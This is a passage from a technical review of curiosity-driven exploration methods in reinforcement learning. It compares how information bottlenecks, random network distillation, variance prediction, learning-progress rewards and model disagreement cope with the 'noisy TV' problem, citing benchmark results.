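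Noise in the laser readings lowered this agent's performance by 8%, compared with 23% and 31% for two agents without a world model. However, Chakraborty ran both this test and the one with randomly moving obstacles after training, when the curiosity reward no longer affected the policy. The results show how robust the trained policy was, but not whether noise would have misled the agent's exploration during training.

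Hidden-state curiosity has also helped with a harder learning problem. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube". They used 60 of the 180 possible commands for training and tested the robots on the other 120. After 60,000 training episodes, robots with curiosity about all their senses succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. Robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 episodes, so the main benefit was faster learning. The experiment had no source of distracting noise.

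### Curiosity-Bottleneck: a code that predicts value

Another way to keep random pictures out of the code is to give the decoder a target that doesn't depend on them. This follows the information bottleneck principle, under which a code should keep what helps to predict a chosen target and discard everything else. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Curiosity-Bottleneck*, chose the value of the current situation as the target, meaning the total task reward that the agent goes on to collect. The training loss is

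L = E[−log p(y|z)] + β KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

where y is the value and p(z) is a fixed bell curve. The curiosity reward is the KL divergence, as in variational state encoding, but the code no longer has to support a reconstruction. If the pictures on a TV make no difference to the task reward, recording them raises the loss, and an ideal code ignores them. This holds for static and for eight familiar pictures alike, and also for pictures that stay on the screen for several frames.

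Kim's group first tested the reward on still images of digits and clothes, using the type of object as the target instead of a value. They made one type rare by removing between 10% and 90% of its images, and added distractions to some of the images. A good reward should rise as the type becomes rarer and should not depend on how rare the distraction is. Their score measures how strongly the reward responds to the rare type compared with the distraction, so a higher score is better.

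| Images and method | Boxes of noise | Noise in every pixel | Patch of another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Curiosity-Bottleneck | 2.57 | 1.76 | 2.82 |
| Digits, random network distillation | 2.29 | 0.57 | 2.18 |
| Clothes, Curiosity-Bottleneck | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.09 |
| Clothes, random network distillation | 1.44 | 0.53 | 1.70 |

A version trained without the KL penalty, which used the width of the code's distribution as its reward, scored between 0.24 and 1.11. The method therefore depends on the pressure to discard other information as well as on predicting the target. The test favors the method because every training image had an informative label, while an agent with sparse rewards gets far less guidance.

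The next test, a grid world called Treasure Hunt, is closer to a real noisy TV because the agent can produce as much noise as it likes. The agent looks for an item that becomes visible only at close range, and a new item appears elsewhere after each find. In one version, boxes of noise appear on the screen when the agent stands still for a while, and in the other they appear when it approaches a corner. Over five runs, Curiosity-Bottleneck collected far more reward than random network distillation, a forward-model reward and a count-based method. Agents with these other rewards often stopped moving or stayed near the corners.

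On three Atari games with sparse rewards, Kim's group added noise boxes to a random tenth of the frames. Curiosity-Bottleneck again did better than the other methods, and it remained competitive without the boxes. These results come from only two runs per method, and the agent had no control over the noise.

### Before the agent has found any reward

A value target is weakest at the start of training, when the agent most needs a curiosity reward. Until the agent finds a task reward, the value is zero everywhere. The decoder can output zero without any information from the code, so the best encoder gives the same output for every image and the curiosity reward disappears.

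Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the target has little influence at this stage, but argue that the reward still works as a general novelty bonus. Training pulls the codes of frequently seen images towards the prior, while the codes of unfamiliar images remain farther away. The agent should therefore explore everything new, including the distractions, until it finds enough reward to identify the task. Their analysis of the agent's network in Treasure Hunt fits this account. The noise boxes strongly influenced the policy early in training, but the agent's position and the likely positions of items mattered more later.

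This early phase depends on incomplete training. The network has to learn to give a constant output for familiar images but not for new ones, and nothing in the loss stops it from giving that output for new images too. If the constant output spreads to all images, the agent loses its novelty bonus before it has found anything. Otherwise, the noisy TV can attract the agent while it has no other reward to draw it away.

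Value is also a narrow prediction target once the agent has found some reward. If an unexplored corridor has the same predicted value as a known dead end, the code does not need to distinguish them. The curiosity reward then depends mostly on differences that matter for the known reward, and these may not lead the agent to a better one. Because the prior is fixed, a situation that the code must distinguish also keeps earning a curiosity reward after the agent has learned all about it.

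### Dynamic Bottleneck: a code that predicts the next state

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, chose a target that is available without any task reward, the features of the next observation. The encoder receives the features s_t of the current observation and the action a_t, and outputs a distribution g(z|s_t, a_t) over codes. The training loss has three parts:

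L = α₁ KL(g(z|s_t, a_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α₂ E[log q(s_{t+1}|z)] − α₃ I_nce

The KL term penalises information in the code, with a standard normal distribution N(0, I) as the prior. The middle term rewards accurate prediction of the next features. The last term, I_nce, is contrastive and is high when the code helps pick out the true next state from a large set of others. As in BYOL-Explore, the target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

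The curiosity reward is the square root of the KL term:

r_t = √KL(g(z|s_t, a_t) ‖ N(0, I))

This reward depends only on the current observation and the action, so the agent can compute it before seeing the outcome. A surprising outcome therefore can't raise the reward for that step. If a TV shows a new random picture at every step, the current picture doesn't help predict the next one, so an ideal code leaves the current picture out and the reward is zero.

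The reward works less well when the pictures follow a fixed order. The code then has to specify which picture comes next, which takes 2.08 nats with eight equally common pictures. The reward therefore settles at √2.08, or about 1.44, even after the agent has long known the order. Dynamic Bottleneck thus avoids rewarding randomness but keeps rewarding variety that the agent can predict. The reward for first pressing the slide projector's button is also hard to predict, because it depends on what the encoder happens to output for an untried combination of picture and action.

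Bai and colleagues base the mathematical argument for their reward on the information that a transition provides about the model's parameters. They show that in simple environments the square root of this information shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. That reward would fade for the playlist. But the version they implement uses one fixed set of parameters instead of a distribution over parameters, and it replaces an average over that distribution with the standard bell curve. With a single set of parameters, there is no uncertainty about them to measure. The implemented reward measures only the amount of information in the code, and the proof of the 1/√N rate doesn't apply to it.

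### Eighteen Atari games with added noise

The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Bai's group trained agents on 18 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward, three times per method, and evaluated them by game score. They compared Dynamic Bottleneck with ICM, disagreement among forward models, and Curiosity-Bottleneck with its task reward set to zero, which makes its target uninformative.

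| Condition | Games in which Dynamic Bottleneck did best |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 15 of 18 |
| Boxes of random noise | 17 of 18 |
| Noise in every pixel | 15 of 18 |
| Previous action repeated with probability 0.25 | 15 of 18 |

Ranking first does not always mean that the agent learned to play. In Solaris, Centipede and TimePilot without added noise, its scores were close to those from random actions. In Tennis, prediction-error methods had an advantage, possibly because fast balls and difficult shots are both hard to predict and useful for winning.

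Dynamic Bottleneck and ICM both failed in Breakout with boxes of noise, where the boxes often cover the ball. Noise in every pixel also lowered Dynamic Bottleneck's score in Breakout, because the ball is too small to stand out. A code can exclude noise only if the noise is distinguishable from the things that matter, and it loses small objects first.

In the other games, pixel noise did little harm to any method, as expected for noise that is equally strong everywhere. The boxes were more disruptive, especially for ICM. Both kinds of noise appeared regardless of what the agent did, whereas in Treasure Hunt, used to test Curiosity-Bottleneck, the agent could seek out or trigger the noise.

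Frame stacking may also have worked against the method. Each observation consists of the four most recent frames, so successive observations share three of them. If noise enters the frames before they are stacked, the noise in one observation helps to predict the next and makes the true next state easy to pick out. Training would then favor a code that records the noise. Bai's group found that the KL penalty was particularly important in noisy games, which would make sense if the other two terms favored keeping some of the noise.

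Drop-Bottleneck, which Jaekyeom Kim and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same principle by deleting features. It learns a probability of dropping each feature of an observation, so that features irrelevant to the prediction target disappear completely. Kim and colleagues used the remaining features to judge novelty in noisy 3D mazes with sparse rewards. Dropped features can no longer add noise to the reward, but the agent also can't notice anything new that only those features would have shown.

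## Rewards that try to remove the unlearnable part of an error

Information bottlenecks keep noise out of the code before the agent computes its reward. Other methods start from an ordinary error and try to remove the part that training cannot reduce. Some change the prediction problem so that randomness causes no error, and some estimate the error that will remain after training and subtract it.

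### Predicting a fixed random function

Random network distillation (RND) changes the prediction problem. One network, f, has random weights and never trains. Another network, f̂, receives the same observation and learns to match f's output. The remaining difference is the reward:

r_t = ‖f̂(o_{t+1}) − f(o_{t+1})‖²

Burda and colleagues list four causes of error: scarce data, a random target, an inadequate model and imperfect training. RND removes two of them. The target is not random, because f always gives the same output for the same observation, and the model is adequate if the architecture of f̂ can represent f.

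Like an autoencoder, f̂ receives the outcome as input, so its error on the TV with eight pictures can fall to 0. RND has no bottleneck, so its error can also fall to 0 on still, detailed walls, where the autoencoder's error stayed at 968. As with the autoencoder, RND's reward doesn't depend on o_t or a_t, so a new transition to a familiar outcome doesn't raise it.

An autoencoder without a bottleneck would be a poor substitute for RND, because it can learn the simple rule of copying any input, and its error then disappears in unfamiliar places too. A random network's outputs are harder to predict in unfamiliar places, because a few examples are little help in working out the rest. In principle, the predictor f̂ could still learn to match the random network f on every input. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on handwritten 0s mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The error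 on new images of the other digit fell as its share of the training data grew, so f̂ had not simply learned to match f everywhere.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also compared RND with forward prediction on six Atari games with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. The forward model predicted the same random features as RND, but from the previous observation and the action. In Montezuma's Revenge, the final average score was 8,152 for RND, 2,497 for an agent without curiosity, and 400 for the forward model. The forward-model agent kept moving between two rooms. Near the boundary, a repeated action could carry it across, so the next screen remained unpredictable even though both rooms were familiar. RND avoids this trap because it predicts features of the screen it is given, so its error can fall once both rooms are familiar,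 just as an autoencoder's error can fall on a TV that shows a few pictures at random.

Endless new static is harder for RND. Each frame has a fixed target, but the agent never sees the same frame twice, so f̂ has to learn how f responds to static in general. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested this in MiniGrid mazes where choosing the action "done" filled about half of the next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise and poorly with it.

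### Reconstructing the surprise

*Beyond Surprise* applies an autoencoder to the error itself. A prediction model such as RND or ICM first produces a surprise u_t, the list of differences between its prediction and the target. The usual reward is the length of this list. The surprise memory instead rewards the agent for surprises that it cannot reconstruct:

r_t = ‖W(q_t) − q_t‖, with q_t = [u_t^e, u_t]

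Here W is the autoencoder and u_t^e is an approximation of u_t built from up to 128 earlier surprises in the same episode. The agent keeps these surprises in a short-term store, which it clears when the episode ends. Without the store, the same surprise would earn the same reward every time until the next training update.

The method removes errors that follow a familiar pattern. On the TV with eight pictures, a forward model's error is the difference between one picture and the average of all eight. These differences vary along seven directions, so a linear autoencoder with a seven-number code can reconstruct them, and the reward falls to 0.

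However, this can also remove the reward for a real discovery. The first press of the slide projector's button produces a surprise equal to the difference between the seventh and third pictures. That difference lies within the same seven directions, so an agent that has already watched the random TV gets no reward for finding out what the button does.

When the agent observes random static, the surprise is also random static. *Beyond Surprise* argues that surprises generally vary less than observations, which makes them easier to reconstruct, but with a pixel-based forward model, the two variances are equal on static. The autoencoder must then be wide enough to copy the noise.

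The noisy TV test used a 3D maze in which an extra action showed the agent a new image of white noise. Finding a red box earned one point. Adding the memory to RND raised its average return by about 25%, to 0.9. PPO without a curiosity reward scored 0.85, so curiosity brought only a small net benefit. The memory narrowed the gap between the curiosity rewards for noise and for other observations, but noise still earned more than any other sampled observation, including the red box.

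The same paper contains the most direct test of a correction to reconstruction error. In three MiniGrid tasks, one agent received an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its reward, while another applied the surprise memory to the differences between observations and their reconstructions. The table gives average task returns over five runs, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No curiosity | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error with memory |
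|---|---|---|---|
| Key-Door | 0.0 | 1.4 | 91.2 |
| Dynamic-Obstacles | −27.0 | −5.1 | 67.5 |
| Lava-Crossing | 78.0 | 29.0 | 70.9 |

In Key-Door, most views look almost empty and have similar reconstruction errors, even when the agent picks up the key. But the memory can distinguish errors of the same size when they affect different parts of the image. In Lava-Crossing, rewarding reconstruction error lowered performance, and using the memory recovered most of the drop.

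None of these three tasks had a noisy TV, so the results show a better exploration signal but not resistance to noise. The memory cannot help when the autoencoder makes no error, because the memory reconstructs a surprise of zero perfectly. Training took about 5 to 6% longer in two Atari comparisons.

### Subtracting a predicted variance

A forward model can also learn how wrong it should expect to be. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues predicts a mean μ_i and a variance v_i for each pixel of the next observation. It subtracts the predicted variance from the squared error:

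r_t = ‖o_{t+1} − μ‖² − κ Σ_i v_i

The weight κ is normally 1. With that weight, the average reward on any random observation is 0 if the model is ideal. On the TV with eight pictures, for example, the squared error and the summed variance are both 0.875, so the reward is 0.

Training minimises the following loss for each pixel:

(o_i − μ_i)²/v_i + c log v_i

Predicting a large variance reduces the first term but increases the logarithm. If the average squared error is e, the best choice is v = e/c, so the predicted variance is correct at c = 1 and ten times too large at c = 0.1.

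The MiniGrid experiments used c = 0.1 and limited the reward to between 0 and 1. With these settings, in an early version of the code, the agent found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With c = 1, the value the formula gives, it found 85 without the TV and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that MiniGrid's sparse observations make the network predict too little uncertainty. The method therefore needed a deliberate overestimate of the noise.

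Overestimating the variance also compensates for a side effect of the limit. Suppose 1,000 pixels of static follow a bell curve with variance 1. The squared error averages 1,000 but varies by about 45 from frame to frame. Even with a perfect variance estimate, replacing negative rewards with 0 leaves an average reward of about 18 per frame. An upper limit of 1 reduces this to about 0.5, which the agent could still collect indefinitely.

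The variance estimate can also include error that the agent should investigate, because it is trained on the model's total error, including the part that more data would remove. If the estimate adjusts to a new room faster than the predicted mean does, the reward disappears before the model has learned the room. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of error may not be fully separated and that the estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, where they could be too high or too low.

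The method nevertheless outperformed RND, ICM's reward, plain pixel prediction and disagreement among several models on Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the games included an action that showed random photographs. Curiosity was the only reward in these tests. Without the photographs, RND and ICM's reward did better. Replacing the photographs with random pixels in Mario trapped the other methods too.

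The Atari game Bank Heist has built-in randomness that can trap a curiosity-driven agent. Banks move at random whenever the player leaves a maze and re-enters, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with ICM's reward learned to cross the maze's edge repeatedly while dropping dynamite. Adding variance prediction to the same features prevented this behavior.

### A code for the unpredictable part only

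*Curiosity in Hindsight* lets the predictor see part of the outcome. Write x_t for the features of what the agent has observed so far. A network called the generator receives x_t, a_t and x_{t+1}, and produces a code z_{t+1}. The predictor f then receives the code along with x_t and a_t. The reward is

r_t = w ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})‖² + log[p(z_{t+1} | x_t, a_t) / p(z_{t+1})]

where w is a weight. The squared distance is a reconstruction error, because the code comes from the outcome itself. If that were the whole reward, the generator could copy x_{t+1} into the code and the error would vanish for every transition, including those the agent doesn't understand. The logarithm penalises this kind of copying. On average, it is zero only when the code contains no information about x_t and a_t, so the code may describe chance events but not predictable consequences.

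The slide projector's button always changes the third picture to the seventh. If all eight pictures are equally common overall and the code copies the outcome, the logarithm is log 8, or 2.08 nats. The whole reward can fall to zero only if the predictor learns what the button does, so that the code no longer has to contain the outcome. On the random TV, however, the code can specify the picture without a penalty, because the picture is unrelated to x_t and a_t.

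This places the method between prediction and reconstruction:

| Model | Information about the outcome | Eight random pictures, after training | First press of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | None | 0.875 | Rewarded |
| Hindsight model | Only what x_t and a_t do not determine | 0 | Rewarded |
| Autoencoder | Whatever fits into the code | 0 | 0 |

In practice, a further network estimates the logarithm by learning to pick the correct code from a batch that includes codes from other transitions. The generator and predictor train against this network, so the method adds two networks and adversarial training. The code must also be large enough to represent the noise. The experiments used codes of 256 numbers and predicted compact features instead of pixels.

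They added the code to BYOL-Explore, the forward-prediction method that Guo and colleagues had recommended only for fairly deterministic tasks. The first test was a maze where four blocks separated the agent from the far end. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two, while RND and the hindsight agent explored the whole maze. When the agent's view filled with random pixels each time it did nothing, BYOL-Explore chose to do nothing endlessly, and RND also did much worse. The hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

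In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the hindsight agent reached most of the rooms on curiosity alone, while BYOL-Explore made almost no progress. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the code did not weaken curiosity in a mostly deterministic game. These experiments used three runs per method. The hindsight agent also did better in most games in a ten-game Atari comparison, but that comparison used only one run per method.

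### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a model's improvement instead of its error. This avoids having to separate noise from novelty, because an error that stays the same produces no reward. But improvement is hard to measure from one observation. Suppose a model moves its output a tenth of the way towards each frame of static. Its squared error on that frame falls by 19%, although the next frame will be just as hard to predict. If the agent measures improvement on the frame it has just trained on, it will receive a reward for static indefinitely.

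Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues published in September 2025, compares the error on a new observation with the error that the previous version of the model would have been expected to make. It uses the logarithm of the mean squared error:

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − log MSE_t

MSE_t is the forward model's current error, and g is an additional network that predicts the log error of the model before its last update. g learns from a queue of recent errors, which holds 100 entries in the 3D maze and 128 in Atari. The reward is zero until the queue is full.

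On the TV with eight pictures, the expected and actual errors are both constant, so the reward settles at zero. With static, the reward settles at zero on average. The logarithm also keeps random variation in the reward small. If a squared error of 1,000 changes by 45 from one frame to the next, the reward changes by only about 0.045.

In the new room from the worked example, each visit multiplied the squared error by 0.81, giving a reward of 0.21 nats. If the error had no lower limit, the agent would receive this reward on every visit, whether the error fell from 100 to 81 or from 0.01 to 0.0081. Sensor noise sets such a limit. If it adds a constant 10 to the squared error, the reward drops to about 0.02 nats after twenty visits. In a nearly noiseless simulation, however, the agent may keep returning for improvements too small to matter.

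LPM may also discourage the first visit to a new room. If g predicts a squared error of 10 and the room produces 100, the reward is −2.3. The reward becomes positive only on later visits, after the model has begun to improve. DySCOVER's adjusted reward has the opposite sign, so it is positive when the error is above the expected level. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward did rise when the agent entered an unexplored region, so fast learning can outweigh the initial penalty.

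Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that under certain conditions the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this bound does not guarantee that a larger reward means more information. The proof also averages the old error over all plausible parameter values, whereas g learns from errors that one changing model made on recent observations.

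### How LPM performed with and without noise

The simplest test used predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits, much like the digit test in Latent Bayesian Surprise. LPM gave similar rewards for both kinds of pair throughout, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA took about 400 steps and temporarily rewarded the two kinds differently, which could attract an agent to noise early in training.

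In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited an average of 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action produced a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, a method based on the distance between states visited the most positions, with an average of 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269, a figure inferred from its overall average, so discounting noise hardly reduced its exploration in this maze.

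The drawback was larger in the Mountain Car test, where a noisy action trapped the agent using the inverse-dynamics reward. The table gives the share of 100 regions that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics reward | 90.9% | 12.8% |

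LPM came first with noise but fifth of seven without it. In the noisy version, its lead over disagreement is smaller than the 14.6-point standard deviation of its own results, so five runs do not establish which is better. Its lead over inverse dynamics is much clearer.

On Atari games with an added action that produced random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without this action scored zero with it.

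LPM needs only one extra network, and Hou and colleagues report that it uses about as much computation as AMA and much less than methods with several forward models. A drawback of the short queue is that it no longer contains errors from places the agent has not visited for a long time. When the agent returns to such a place, g has to infer the old error from errors in other places.

### Rewarding error above a learned baseline

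Curiosity-Critic (Bhaskara and Wang, April 2026) starts from a broader measure of progress, because an update to the model can improve or worsen its predictions for everything the agent has seen before. The ideal reward would add up the change in error over all past transitions, but recomputing every old error at every step would take too long.

Bhaskara and Wang simplify the calculation with a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel. If the error on one transition falls from 10 to 7 to 4 and stays there, the improvements add up to 6, the initial error minus the final one. Without discounting, the total reward over a training run is therefore the sum, over all visited transitions, of the error when the agent visited the transition minus the error on it at the end of training. The reward for an individual step may still differ from that in the original formula.

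The final error is unknown during training, so another network, the critic φ, estimates it:

r_t = e_t − φ(s_t, a_t)

Here e_t is the model's current error. After each update, the model recomputes its error on the same transition, and the critic learns to predict this new error. Predicting one number should be easier than predicting a whole observation, so the critic can detect noise before the model has finished learning. Setting φ to zero gives Schmidhuber's original reward, and using the new error directly gives the one-step improvement.

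The critic is trained to predict the error after one update, rather than after all updates. If it predicted this error perfectly, the average reward would equal the one-step improvement, which also falsely rewards static. Any advantage over the older one-step reward must come from steadier estimates, a delay in the critic's learning, or the critic's generalisation between places.

If the critic's baseline underestimates the noise, the reward stays high and the agent returns, which gives the critic more data to correct it. If the baseline overestimates the noise in a learnable place, the agent gets little reward for returning, and the mistake may last. In the experiments, 30% of actions were random, which would bring the agent back occasionally.

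### The grid-world comparison

The test used the 30-by-30 grid with fixed patterns in one half and static in the other. Each method trained the same world model, which predicted a cell's pixels from its row and column, for 35,000 steps. The table shows the final error on the fixed patterns and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in the patterned half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
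|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND fed the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random actions | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND fed the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, one baseline per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

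The two versions of RND show how much its robustness depends on the input. When RND received the pixels, every visit to the noisy half produced a new image and a new error. The version that received the row and column had one fixed target per cell, so its reward faded with repeated visits, as a count-based bonus does. This version escaped the static, but its reward did not favor cells with learnable patterns. An agent that has only a camera cannot use this version unless something first extracts the agent's position from the images.

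The neural critic also made learning faster. The model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND given the position and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The version with a separate baseline for each cell took 25,300 steps, which suggests that generalising between cells was important.

This grid makes that generalisation unusually easy because the critic receives the column, which alone determines whether a cell is noisy. The static also makes the critic's task easier. Every pixel is black or white, so the best prediction has the same error, 7.07, on every frame, and the critic doesn't need to average over random variation.

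Static that follows a bell curve would be harder to handle. The distance between an ideal prediction and a frame would have a standard deviation of about 0.71. Bhaskara and Wang replace negative rewards with zero, so even a perfect baseline would leave an average reward of about 0.28 per frame. Keeping the negative values would remove this leftover reward, but a poor early baseline could then produce negative rewards in useful places.

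Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the errors in the table. The agent with visit counts spent more time there than the random agent, yet its model ended with more than twice the error. The model trains on each observation only once, as it arrives, so the order of visits may matter as well as their number. Long stretches of static could disrupt what the model has already learned. Bhaskara and Wang leave tests in larger environments, such as Atari and simulated robots, to future work.

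### Disagreement among several models

Rewarding disagreement between models avoids having to estimate the error that remains after training. Several forward models start from different weights and train on the agent's experience, and the reward is how much their predictions differ. On a TV showing random images, the models should all converge to the same average picture, so their disagreement fades even though each still makes errors. In an unfamiliar place, their predictions still differ because they have had too little data to converge.

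Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, short for conditional information gain, refine this idea for agents that plan with a world model:

r_t = log(K_t + σ²d − c_t)

K_t is the models' disagreement at step t of an imagined sequence, σ²d is an estimate of ordinary noise across the d numbers in the code, and c_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same sequence account for. Because of c_t, the agent gains less from planning to investigate the same uncertainty twice.

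When an action-dependent noisy TV was added to three MiniGrid tasks, RND and ICM almost stopped succeeding, while CIG and a simpler disagreement reward continued to succeed. CIG did better than the simpler reward in all three. Joseph's group used five forward models, which takes more computation than using one model with a baseline. Disagreement can also fail when the agent keeps finding new noise, as it did in the Mario test with random pixels.

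### Progress in reconstruction error

None of these groups used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to compute a reward for learning progress, or for error above a learned baseline. The surprise memory came closest, but it rewards unfamiliar patterns of error rather than improvement. The method could be extended to reconstruction error, because the derivation by Bhaskara and Wang works for any consistent measure of error. They also note that the baseline includes whatever error a model of limited capacity cannot remove, and this is the main irreducible error in an autoencoder.

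A simple version would be

r_t = ‖o_{t+1} − D(E(o_{t+1}))‖² − b(o_{t+1})

where b predicts the error that will remain after training. On a still, detailed wall or a screen of static, the error of 968 and the baseline would cancel on average. In the new room, the squared error of 100 would earn a reward until the autoencoder learned to reconstruct it, provided that b did not start too high.

The baseline should take o_{t+1} as input, as well as o_t and a_t. Suppose a door opens with equal probability onto a plain room, where the error is 0, or a gravel yard, where it is 968. A baseline that depends only on o_t and a_t settles at the average, 484. If the agent then replaces negative rewards with zero, it receives an average reward of 242 each time it opens the door, even though both places are familiar. A baseline that also takes o_{t+1} as input can subtract the correct amount for each place,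 but its estimate is unreliable for images unlike its training data.

Variance prediction could provide such a baseline if the decoder estimated each pixel's variance along with the image. Disagreement is less promising because linear autoencoders trained separately on the same data learn the same main directions. They would reconstruct an unfamiliar image in the same wrong way, so their disagreement would be zero.

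Because objects share the code, a TV can displace the key from it, which raises the reconstruction error on the key even though the key hasn't changed. The baseline then adjusts to this error as if it were permanent, which removes the remaining incentive to look at the key. If the code later represents the key again, the error falls, and an agent rewarded for improvement could receive reward for relearning the key.

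Subtracting a baseline also cannot help when reconstruction error is too low from the start. The autoencoder reconstructs a foggy room well on the first visit, so there is little error to reduce. On the first press of the slide projector's button, both the error and the correct baseline are zero. The agent would need a forward model, or a code restricted as *Curiosity in Hindsight* proposes, to detect that anything new had happened.
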